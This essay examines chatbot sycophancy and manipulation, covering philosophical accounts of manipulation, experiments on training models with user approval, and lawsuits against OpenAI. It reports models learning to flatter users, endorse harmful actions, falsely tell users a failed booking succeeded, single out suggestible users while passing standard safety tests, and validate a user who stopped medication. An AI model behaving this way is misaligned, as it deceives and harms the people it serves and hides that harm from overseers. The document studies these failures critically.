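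Kate Manne gives an example of well-meant manipulation in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a paper from a 2012 workshop at Bowling Green State University. The heroine of the film *Amélie* secretly arranges other people's happiness. She engineers a love affair and convinces a widow that the husband who left her had wanted to come back. Manne finds this creepy, although Amélie has no dark motive and mostly makes people happy. Manne argues that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but the manipulator need not have planned it or understood her own motives.

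On this account, a company can manipulate its users even if it sincerely believes it is only being helpful. Manne's description of the manipulator's attitude fits a careless company less well. She says, roughly, that manipulators see other people as playthings and try to make them feel, think or behave in fairly specific ways. Approval is specific enough to meet the second condition, and OpenAI measured it closely. But an engineer who watches a chart of return visits is not obviously toying with users, and a company that studies its users' distress is taking them more seriously than that.

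Manne also explains what is wrong with giving people pleasure they did not ask for. In her view, a good thing benefits someone only if that person is willing to have it and to receive it in that way. A surprise party is acceptable because the friends who plan it can presume the guest would welcome it. Amélie could not presume this, because she was meddling with near strangers.

A chatbot company deals with hundreds of millions of strangers, who disagree about whether they want praise. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* that Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers from chatbots. Another user complained of wanting to scream when ChatGPT praised a technical question before answering it. A company that flatters everybody by default cannot assume that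 they would all welcome it. It could assume this much more safely about people who had knowingly picked a flattering personality from a menu.

Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen think the company's purpose matters more. Their 2022 chapter on commercial online design is subtitled *When Roads Are Paved with Bad Intentions*. If they are right, the same reminder to return tomorrow may be innocent in an app that helps people take their medicine and suspect in one that sells its users' attention. But a commercial purpose alone can't make influence manipulative, since a baker also wants her customers to come back. The purpose has to shape the influence at the customer's expense, and OpenAI's record on that is mixed.

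### The model as manipulator

If Baron and Manne are right that manipulation requires an intention, a model can manipulate someone only if it has intentions. Klenk avoids this requirement by treating a system's function as its aim.

Germani and Spitale (2026) think that even calling a model sycophantic attributes too much to it. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, they propose reserving the word for people. They point out that the Greek original referred to an informer who denounced others, often falsely. The meaning later shifted from slanderer to flatterer, but a sycophant always acted for a purpose. They argue that a model has no purposes, so it can only be complacent, meaning that it tends to let users' claims stand. Developers can be sycophantic because they have something to gain.

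They pair the two in three combinations.

| Developers | Model | How this comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Not sycophantic | May be complacent | Well-meaning developers reward users' short-term satisfaction and get agreement as a result |
| Sycophantic | Complacent | Developers exploit the model's agreement to keep users comfortable and coming back |
| Not sycophantic | Not complacent | Developers reward correction and penalise uncritical agreement |

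A practical advantage of the proposal is that researchers can measure complacency without guessing at motives, for instance by counting how often a model accepts a false premise or checking how much its answer changes when a user rephrases the question. The proposal also directs attention to the people who choose the rewards.

But the scheme has no separate place for a careless company. A developer who suspects that her model flatters people and doesn't check is hardly well-meaning in the first row's sense, but she isn't exploiting the flattery either. Germani and Spitale would presumably put her in the first row, alongside a developer who had no warning. Much of the argument about OpenAI concerns the difference between these two developers.

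"Complacent" is also too mild a word for some of what models do. In one test conversation that Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted from a real incident for *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a user says that he has stopped taking his medication and is on a spiritual path. The chatbot answers that it is proud of him and honours his journey, which goes well beyond failing to object. Germani and Spitale themselves note that complacency ordinarily means being satisfied and failing to respond to risk. That seems to describe the managers who approved the April update better than the model they released.

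Their argument shows that a critic who says the model manipulates must either attribute intentions to it or use "manipulates" in Klenk's looser sense, for a system whose function is to influence people without regard to their reasons. The claim is plausible in the looser sense, but then the model is not at fault, and the company bears all the blame for building and releasing it.

### The responsibility gap

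A company might accept that its model has a manipulative function and still deny that anyone is responsible. The usual philosophical argument for this comes from Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Matthias assumes that someone is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behaviour. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine normally can. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour in response to experience, so its maker and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that nobody meets these conditions for some of the things such machines do.

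In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026), who work for the company Bertix AI, apply the argument to people who ask chatbots for advice about money, health and love. They argue that such a user seems to be talking to an understanding counsellor, but there is no counsellor to hold to account. The model only estimates which words are likely to come next, and nobody can explain exactly what caused it to produce the ones it did. Responsibility ends up spread among designers, service providers, regulators and the user.

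However, Bertina and Shakeri also say that a model's behaviour reflects a history of design decisions, training data and fine-tuning. People made those decisions and could have made others. A chatbot company can also test each version, decide when to release it, and withdraw it afterwards, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It has more control than the makers of a machine that keeps learning after they have sold it.

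The better reply to Matthias is that a developer can predict a kind of behaviour without predicting each instance. Suppose she tests a model on 1,000 hopeless business plans and it praises 300 of them. She can't predict whether it will praise the man's shop, but if 10,000 people ask about plans like his, she can expect about 3,000 of them to get undeserved praise.

Germani and Spitale come close to this reply when they write that complacency is "possibly a predictable outcome of incentive structures" that favour comfort. The "possibly" is needed because they don't test whether developers did predict it. They also say that no single party fully controls how a model affects what people believe, since developers, platform owners, other companies that deploy the model and regulators all have a part. That is a fair description of the industry, but OpenAI itself trained GPT-4o, ran ChatGPT and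 chose when to launch each update, so responsibility was much less divided.

The reply works only if the description of the behaviour is specific enough to act on. Any developer who trains on approval can predict that the model will do whatever pleases people, but she learns very little from that about what to guard against. Flattery was specific enough by 2025, because researchers had been testing for sycophancy for about three years. If training had produced a harmful style nobody had seen before, the company would have had a much better excuse, at least until the first reports arrived.

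Closing the gap makes the company answerable for the flattery, but it does not show that the company manipulated anyone. Similarly, a brewery has not hit anyone when its customers get into fights, even if it could foresee the fights and perhaps should answer for them.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

On Klenk's account in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, the man could have been manipulated even if the company was only careless and the model has no intentions. Klenk separates what makes someone a manipulator from what makes a belief or action manipulated, and argues that the second depends on whether an injustice explains the belief or action in the right way.

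Klenk asks readers to imagine that Iago is a cyborg. Othello's belief that his wife is unfaithful would be just as bad, for the same reason, so what is wrong with it doesn't depend on what Iago is. Klenk then imagines a case without the injustice, in which Othello comes to the same belief because of a bad dream. His story would be tragic, but nobody would say he was manipulated. Klenk concludes that technology can leave people manipulated even if it has no intentions, as long as it helps bring about an injustice.

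On this account, the man with the shop could have been manipulated even though nobody intended it. He would have to show that the flattering answer wronged him, perhaps because he was entitled to an honest opinion when he asked for one, and that this wrong explains why he signed the lease. The company's carelessness might itself be the wrong. So a critic who accuses the company only of careless exposure can still say that its users were manipulated.

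Many injustices explain what people do without being manipulation. A man who walks home because someone stole his bus fare acts as he does because of an injustice, but the thief hasn't manipulated him. Klenk says that the injustice must explain the behaviour "in the relevant sense", and without that phrase the account would count cases like this one as manipulation. The phrase fits the shop case better, since the flattery changed that man's beliefs about his plan, while the theft only took away an option.

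On the evidence so far, "careless release" best describes OpenAI's April launch. The company sought users' approval but probably didn't know that flattery was producing it. Calling OpenAI a manipulator is more reasonable for its conduct after it understood that users had been responding to flattery, and more reasonable still if it later gave their approval enough weight to bring the flattery back.

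### Whom users hold responsible

Users disagree about whom to blame. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 short conversations, each with two possible replies in random order, one of which used a manipulative tactic. The interviewers asked whether either reply felt manipulative, and defined the tactic for anyone who had not noticed it. Participants who saw manipulation then said who was responsible.

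Whom participants blamed varied with the tactic. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, eight blamed the model, two blamed the user and two blamed nobody. When it supported its answer with academic references that it seemed to have made up, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by excessive flattery, one of them saying that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. Some participants wouldn't choose, and one said that the company's disclaimer put it in "a grey area".

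Shi and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on deceptive websites, in which people overwhelmingly blamed the business. A hidden unsubscribe button looks deliberate, whereas a chatbot's made-up reference looks like a malfunction. Their participants tended to blame the company when they thought it had designed the behaviour, and the model or the user when the behaviour seemed normal. If that pattern holds more widely, a company whose chatbot gently flatters people may escape blame because its users mistake the flattery for politeness.

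The sample was small, young and unrepresentative, and participants judged someone else's conversation rather than advice they had relied on. Noshin and colleagues studied people discussing their own experiences in 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. They did not count whom people held responsible. But some users saw ChatGPT's closing offers to do more as people-pleasing designed to keep them engaged, and one thought it seemed optimised to agree with people instead of informing them. Those users saw a purpose behind the chatbot's manner, and that purpose would have to be the company's.

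Neither study can settle who manipulates the user. Shi and colleagues asked participants who was responsible. Those who answered "the company" might have meant that it manipulated the user, that it released a manipulative model, or only that it should have been more careful.

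## Whether the training signal causes the influence, and whether better ones were available

Anyone who calls a company manipulative or careless because its chatbot flatters users assumes that the training signal caused the flattery and that a better signal was available. If the model would have flattered the man with the shop anyway, training on thumbs-up ratings is not why he didn't get an honest answer. And if every practical signal leads to about as much flattery, the company had no better option. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, mostly on small models and often with simulated users.

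### From raters' preferences to flattery

Approval training can cause flattery only if people sometimes prefer flattering answers and training turns that preference into behaviour. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for both in the Anthropic paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first confirmed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They also often backed down when users challenged correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

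The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of responses that human raters had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would pick a response, holding the others constant. No feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but raters also favoured truthful responses.

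Training can magnify a preference as small as six points. Developers commonly reward a model for high scores while penalising it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, it would multiply the odds of a flattering answer by e^(d/β), where d is the extra reward for flattery and β is the strength of the penalty. If raters prefer flattery 56% of the time, a standard reward model sets d at ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Suppose the model flatters in 10% of its answers before this training.

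| Penalty for drifting (β) | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 124 | 93% |

These figures assume that the flattering answer scores no worse than the honest one on any other feature. If the honest answer is more truthful, and raters reward truth as much as flattery, d falls to zero and training has no effect on flattery.

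Whether raters prefer a true answer depends on how the model presents it. The same researchers tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on their 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, though on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A developer can therefore gain some approval by improving honest answers, at least where raters can follow the explanation.

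Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since found a weaker preference for agreeable responses than many critics assume (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They point out that agreement is a fault only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it. They had a language model grade how agreeable each response was in three sets of human comparisons. They then took the share of cases where people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share where people preferred the less agreeable one.

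| Comparisons | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Meta trains chatbots on human preferences, so it has an interest in finding those preferences harmless. But the grader's verdicts matched human labels about 92% of the time, and two other graders produced gaps in the same direction. The second row is more awkward for developers. It covers Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LM Arena, the site whose rankings Altman told staff to top in December 2025. On most subjects its visitors prefer agreement only slightly, so a developer that looked only at the overall gap would miss how strongly they prefer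 it when a user is wrong about how he has treated someone.

### Experiments that train on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a developer trains a model on users' ratings, which studies of existing ratings cannot show. The researchers took a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, let it talk to users simulated by other language models, and repeatedly trained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

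In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to do this within a few rounds of training. In another setting, users asked for a flight or a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give the chatbot lower ratings when it mentioned the error, so training favoured answers that claimed the booking had succeeded or talked the user out of the trip. These answers were deceptive rather than flattering, and users approved of them because they could not see what had gone wrong.

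The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting easy to win over with encouragement. The trained model encouraged those users to do harm and gave the rest sensible advice. It could tell them apart by hints in their background information, which the researchers had written to suggest that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users give less clear hints. The researchers also concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real users who rate this way would be enough to cause the problem. That is a good argument that the danger is real, though it leaves open how often it would occur in a product that also rewards accuracy.

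El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience instead of the person asking for help. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience with 20 personas compared pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then checked the trained models' messages for falsehoods and other harms, and found an increase in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the untrained models.

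The increases look larger as percentage changes than as rates. After training, the rate of disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that these came from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised deception by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

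One model's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its share of simulated sales barely changed. Training on an audience's choices may therefore increase falsehood even when the audience doesn't reward it, perhaps because further training weakens a model's earlier habits. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help to test that explanation. El and Zou also asked real people to choose between the two product descriptions in each of 925 pairs from one of the sales experiments. People picked the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, which suggests that its persuasiveness was not limited to simulated customers.

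Both experiments support the claim that rewarding approval can cause manipulative behaviour, including behaviour that nobody asked for. Neither used a reward like OpenAI's, which combined approval with several other signals.

### Flattery with other causes

A model can be sycophantic before anyone trains it on preferences. Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning and found sycophancy at the start, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed. This is unsurprising, since people often agree with each other in the text that models learn from. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. But two kinds decreased in a separate test, in which the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest.

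This evidence weakens the claim that approval training creates flattery from nothing, but it does less to excuse developers. The researchers observe that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, and this one did not. A developer who starts with a flattering model still chooses the reward that leaves the flattery in place.

A/B tests are a less likely cause than reinforcement learning. Accepting or rejecting one update provides at most one bit of information, and choosing among eight finished models provides at most three. The effect of choosing also depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose five candidates vary at random in how much users like them. On average, the most popular will be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in popularity. If popularity and flattery have a correlation of 0.5 among the candidates, it will also be about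 0.58 standard deviations above the mean in flattery. That is a very small difference if the candidates are nearly identical, but a large one if one of them had unusually heavy approval training.

The A/B tests in April 2025 probably mattered more as a missed chance to stop the update than as a cause of the model's flattery, since training had already produced the model.

Memory is another possible cause of that failure, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user immediately before a question designed to invite undeserved agreement. Without any retraining, the profile raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model that failed.

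OpenAI could separate the causes by training four versions of the update (with only the thumbs signal, with only the change to memory, with both, and with neither) and comparing how often each one flattered people. Outsiders can't do this without the company's data, weights and training code. The best public evidence about GPT-4o is therefore OpenAI's diagnosis that user feedback had helped to weaken the signal holding sycophancy in check, and the experiments make that diagnosis more believable. But the diagnosis and the experiments can't show how much of the flattery came from feedback, or that approval training explains flattery in other companies' chatbots.

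### Effects on users and their ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, studied how flattery affects people and whether they reward it. They first compared human judges with 11 models, four of them proprietary (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and seven open (from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral). The prompts included 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000.

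The models sided with the poster in 51% of the disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. On ordinary advice, they affirmed users at a rate 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The researchers summarise this as affirming users "49% more often than humans". That figure seems to be an average gap in percentage points, because the human rate in the disputes was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

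The rates for advice requests and harmful actions exclude responses that neither clearly endorsed the action nor clearly declined to. A typical model gave a clear verdict on about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful actions, so a 47% rate means that it endorsed roughly one in ten of the whole set, which is still far too many but much less than half.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to affirm their actions or not to. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

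| Experiment | People | Change in feeling in the right | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The changes are differences between people who received the affirming replies and people who received the others. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

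Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments they also trusted the chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher. Ratings and return, the measures developers commonly use, were therefore both higher for the version that left people less willing to make amends.

Every reply either affirmed the participants or disapproved of them. Without a neutral condition, nobody can tell how far flattery reduced people's willingness to apologise and how far criticism increased it. The researchers explain that participants often took attempts at neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, nobody else had judged the conflicts, so agreeing with some participants may have been correct. All three experiments measured intentions after one exchange, not whether people apologised or came back.

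An earlier preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reported two of these experiments, with 1,604 people. It gave the overall gap as 50% and did not test whether people thought a reply came from a human. The main results were otherwise the same. The preprint came out in October 2025, so when Altman asked for better use of user signals that December, anyone at OpenAI could already have read experimental evidence that users reward flattery that makes them worse at settling disputes.

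In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepts the experimental findings and calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on what users prefer. According to the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Meng also questions the human baselines, which included highly rated online comments. A friend might side with the poster more often than strangers on Reddit do. In their *Response*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) agree that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They add that judgements from paid crowdworkers gave similar results.

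This study alone is not enough to support Meng's claim about prediction, because it compared finished models and did not train any on approval. The study and the training experiments together make a reasonable case, since people reward the flattery and models trained on such rewards can learn to produce it.

### Better signals

If a company loses some approval by making its chatbot honest, the size of that loss affects how much one can fairly ask of the company. Cheng and colleagues found a 13% difference in how likely people said they were to return, which is a rough guide to the loss. It may overstate the loss, because the less popular chatbot disapproved of people instead of merely being candid. A warm, humanlike style would be an easy way to soften candour, but in their first experiment it had no significant effect on the ratings for quality or the likelihood of return.

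An improvement that took almost no extra work was available in 2023. Sharma and colleagues began every conversation their preference model scored with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Choosing answers with this version consistently led to less sycophancy than choosing them with the original. In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the most difficult misconceptions. The original preference model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The ideal judge presumably picked sycophantic answers only when none of the answers to a misconception were truthful.

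A developer can also keep training on human approval but change whom it asks and what it asks them. In Community Alignment, annotators from several countries compared four responses at a time and showed almost no overall preference for agreement. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, the annotators leaned 7.7 points towards less agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest collecting more data of this kind and rebalancing it so that agreeable answers aren't favoured where users need correcting. They did not train a model on the rebalanced data, so the benefit is untested.

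Developers can avoid using users' ratings by training on written principles instead. The developer describes a good answer, and a second language model, the judge, scores responses against the description. The wording matters a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked Claude to turn them into scoring instructions. The request didn't mention flattery, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

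Researchers trained a small model separately under each set of instructions and under an opposite set. After 1,000 steps, undeserved agreement averaged 39.88% with the attractive values and 36.93% with their opposites, against 37.89% with a neutral judge. The attractive values produced more of it in all 20 pairs, and the gap grew as training went on. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. So a company can bring flattery back through kindly worded principles, although the effect was modest. None of the principles tested came close to removing flattery.

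Telling a model to be truthful doesn't help much if its training rewards something else. El and Zou's models misrepresented products even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

Penalising empty agreement addresses the problem more directly. In the shop example, taking 0.2 off the flattering answer's score would put the honest answer back ahead, even at a weight of 1.0. But it is hard to tell which agreement is empty. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers agree with users when they shouldn't, and that a grader makes mistakes 8% of the time in both directions, which is about how often the Meta team's grader disagreed with people. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader would correctly penalise 92 and wrongly penalise 72. Nearly half the penalties would fall on acceptable answers, and the model might start disputing things users had got right.

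Williams and colleagues tried a related remedy, using language models as judges to remove bad conversations from the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour somewhat, but in some settings the model's manipulation became subtler. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to stop the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

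### Measuring benefit later

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should reward chatbots for how users fare after a conversation. Useful measures would include whether users regret a decision and whether they make progress towards their own goals. The paper also proposes an optional mode in which users pick a role for the chatbot, such as a coach who challenges them, and can overrule its advice. Because users would choose the mode, a company could offer it without deciding for everyone how much candour they need.

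They admit that such outcomes are hard to train on. If the man with the shop talks to a chatbot 300 times in a year and then reports that he regrets the lease, the developer has one disappointing result and 300 conversations that might explain it. Training tends to favour signals that arrive immediately and in large numbers, as thumbs ratings do. A company would also have to ask people about their lives months later, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

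The same information is much easier to use for comparing finished models. Suppose, using invented rates, that 15% of people who take a chatbot's advice about a big decision later regret it, and that a more candid version would cut that to 12%. A trial with about 2,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's study with MIT had about a quarter as many participants in total, so OpenAI could have run such a trial, though it would have taken months longer than an A/B test. Anderson and colleagues argue for their proposal without testing it, and regret might depend far more on people's circumstances than on the chatbot.

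### Tests that can stop a launch

A developer can test for sycophancy, and find it before users do, without solving any of these training problems, though acting on a bad result takes more work than running the test. The Meta team's test has 3,298 questions, and running it under all 13 of their conditions takes about 43,000 answers per model, far fewer than the millions of paired answers that ChatGPT showed users each day.

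Without a user profile, the 14 models wrongly agreed in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases. They included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Claude models from 2025 and 2026, and some of the Claude models were close to zero. So a developer can sell a capable chatbot that almost never fails this test. We can't tell from the scores which training signals produced the difference, or whether the best models also contradict people who are right, which the researchers counted as a separate fault. The scores also don't prove that OpenAI could have done as well in April 2025.

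A model can also score low because the test is easy. Across the 14 models, the average rate was 14.0% when users seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% when they did not. A company could approve a model that flatters the people least likely to question it if its tests used polite, open-minded questions and left out the personal information that the model's memory feature would add.

Averages can hide the worst cases. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. If a model encourages only the most suggestible 2% of users to do harm, a test on 1,000 typical users will include about 20 of them. The model could fail with all 20 and its failure rate would still be only 2%, so a company that allowed up to 5% would launch it. To catch such a model, the company would have to test it separately on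 vulnerable users and set a limit for that group.

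## How courts and regulators are treating the question

A court can hold a chatbot company liable without deciding whether it cares about its users. Most of the claims against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT was defective, that the company took too little care, or that it misled the public about safety. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on the merits of these claims or set a trial date. The best evidence so far of how courts will describe any fault comes from the claimants' allegations and from early rulings that let similar claims against other companies proceed.

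| Claim | Who makes it | State of mind to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Users and families | None |
| Negligence | Users and families, Florida, Oregon | None, only a lack of reasonable care |
| Negligence based on California's law against encouraging suicide | Four of the first eight coordinated cases | Deliberate encouragement |
| Misleading or unfair trade practices | Florida, Oregon and eight other states | Usually none for the basic violation |
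| Gross negligence | Florida | Conscious disregard or indifference |

### Suits by users and families

Adam Raine's parents argue that OpenAI is strictly liable for his death, so they need not prove that it was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they say ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Under a second test available in California, if claimants show that a design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI would then have to justify the weight it gave to users' approval.

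In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could handle the questions they share. The coordination does not indicate which side is right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the claimants' request for coordination, which described eight of the twelve cases. Five of those eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

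Four of the eight cases also rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law can itself count as a failure of care. The claimants cite a law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. Negligence normally requires no particular state of mind, but here the claimants have to show that somebody acted deliberately. Training a chatbot to win approval is not a deliberate encouragement of suicide, even if it made such encouragement more likely. The claim would be much easier to prove if courts presumed, as Ayres and Balkin suggest, that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions.

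More families have sued since. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports a case that Kristie Carrier filed in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer. Carrier alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in 18 months and that OpenAI never intervened. She argues that the sycophancy OpenAI admitted in April 2025 affected ChatGPT throughout that period. The admission is weak support for this, because it covered an update that OpenAI withdrew within days, while the complaint's count starts in January 2024. Carrier would need evidence that earlier versions had the same fault.

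Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents claimants, announced three more suits in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The group says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. If a jury accepted this, it would rule out some other explanations but would not prove that the chatbot caused his death. In the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The group accuses OpenAI of negligence in the title of its announcement and of a "deliberate and voluntary decision" in the text. Lawyers often plead both, since they can later drop the claim that is harder to prove.

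### OpenAI's answers in court

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company as blaming the death "in whole or in part" on his misuse of ChatGPT. The words "or in part" matter because California juries can divide fault between the parties, so OpenAI might persuade a jury that Adam's conduct contributed to his death and still have to pay part of the damages.

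OpenAI has also called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Strict liability traditionally covers products, not services, so the defective design claims would probably fail if a court accepted this argument. The negligence claims could continue, because service providers also owe reasonable care. The article therefore goes too far when it says the argument would decide the matter.

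In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim claims that ChatGPT failed to recognize the pattern in the gunman's questions. Her complaint is mostly about missed warnings and information he should not have received, so a ruling for OpenAI would do little to clarify liability for flattery.

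Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. In a federal lawsuit against OpenAI, his estate says ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case because a similar one was already under way in California's state courts, as MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing US product lability claims* (2026) explains. The court let the case continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but that does not establish that the estate's allegations are true.

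### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In an important early ruling on chatbots, a federal court in Florida in May 2025 allowed Megan Garcia to proceed with claims about Character.AI's design and missing warnings. She had sued the chatbot's maker after her 14-year-old son died by suicide.

Lawyers describe the ruling differently. National Law Review says the court determined that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says this question remained open. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, helps explain the difference. It describes a ruling that a chatbot was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than from ideas or expression. The judge in Garcia was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that the allegations were true. She did not find that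 the design was defective, and the case settled before the court reached the merits.

Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers users' right to receive what a chatbot writes. The court accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said it was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, summarises this as a ruling that the output is not protected speech. The court's wording is more cautious, so OpenAI can still make the same argument elsewhere.

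Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* presents both sides of the argument over liability. One opponent of liability says people should be able to create works without fearing that a jury will hold them responsible for harmful behaviour by a tiny fraction of their audience. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, replies that speech is not always protected, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Her reply is persuasive for the most serious conversations but less so for ordinary flattery, since no state punishes a person for praising a friend's bad business plan.

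### The state attorneys general

States can sue a company for misleading consumers without finding an injured user to bring the case, as Florida did when it sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices, as well as negligence and gross negligence.

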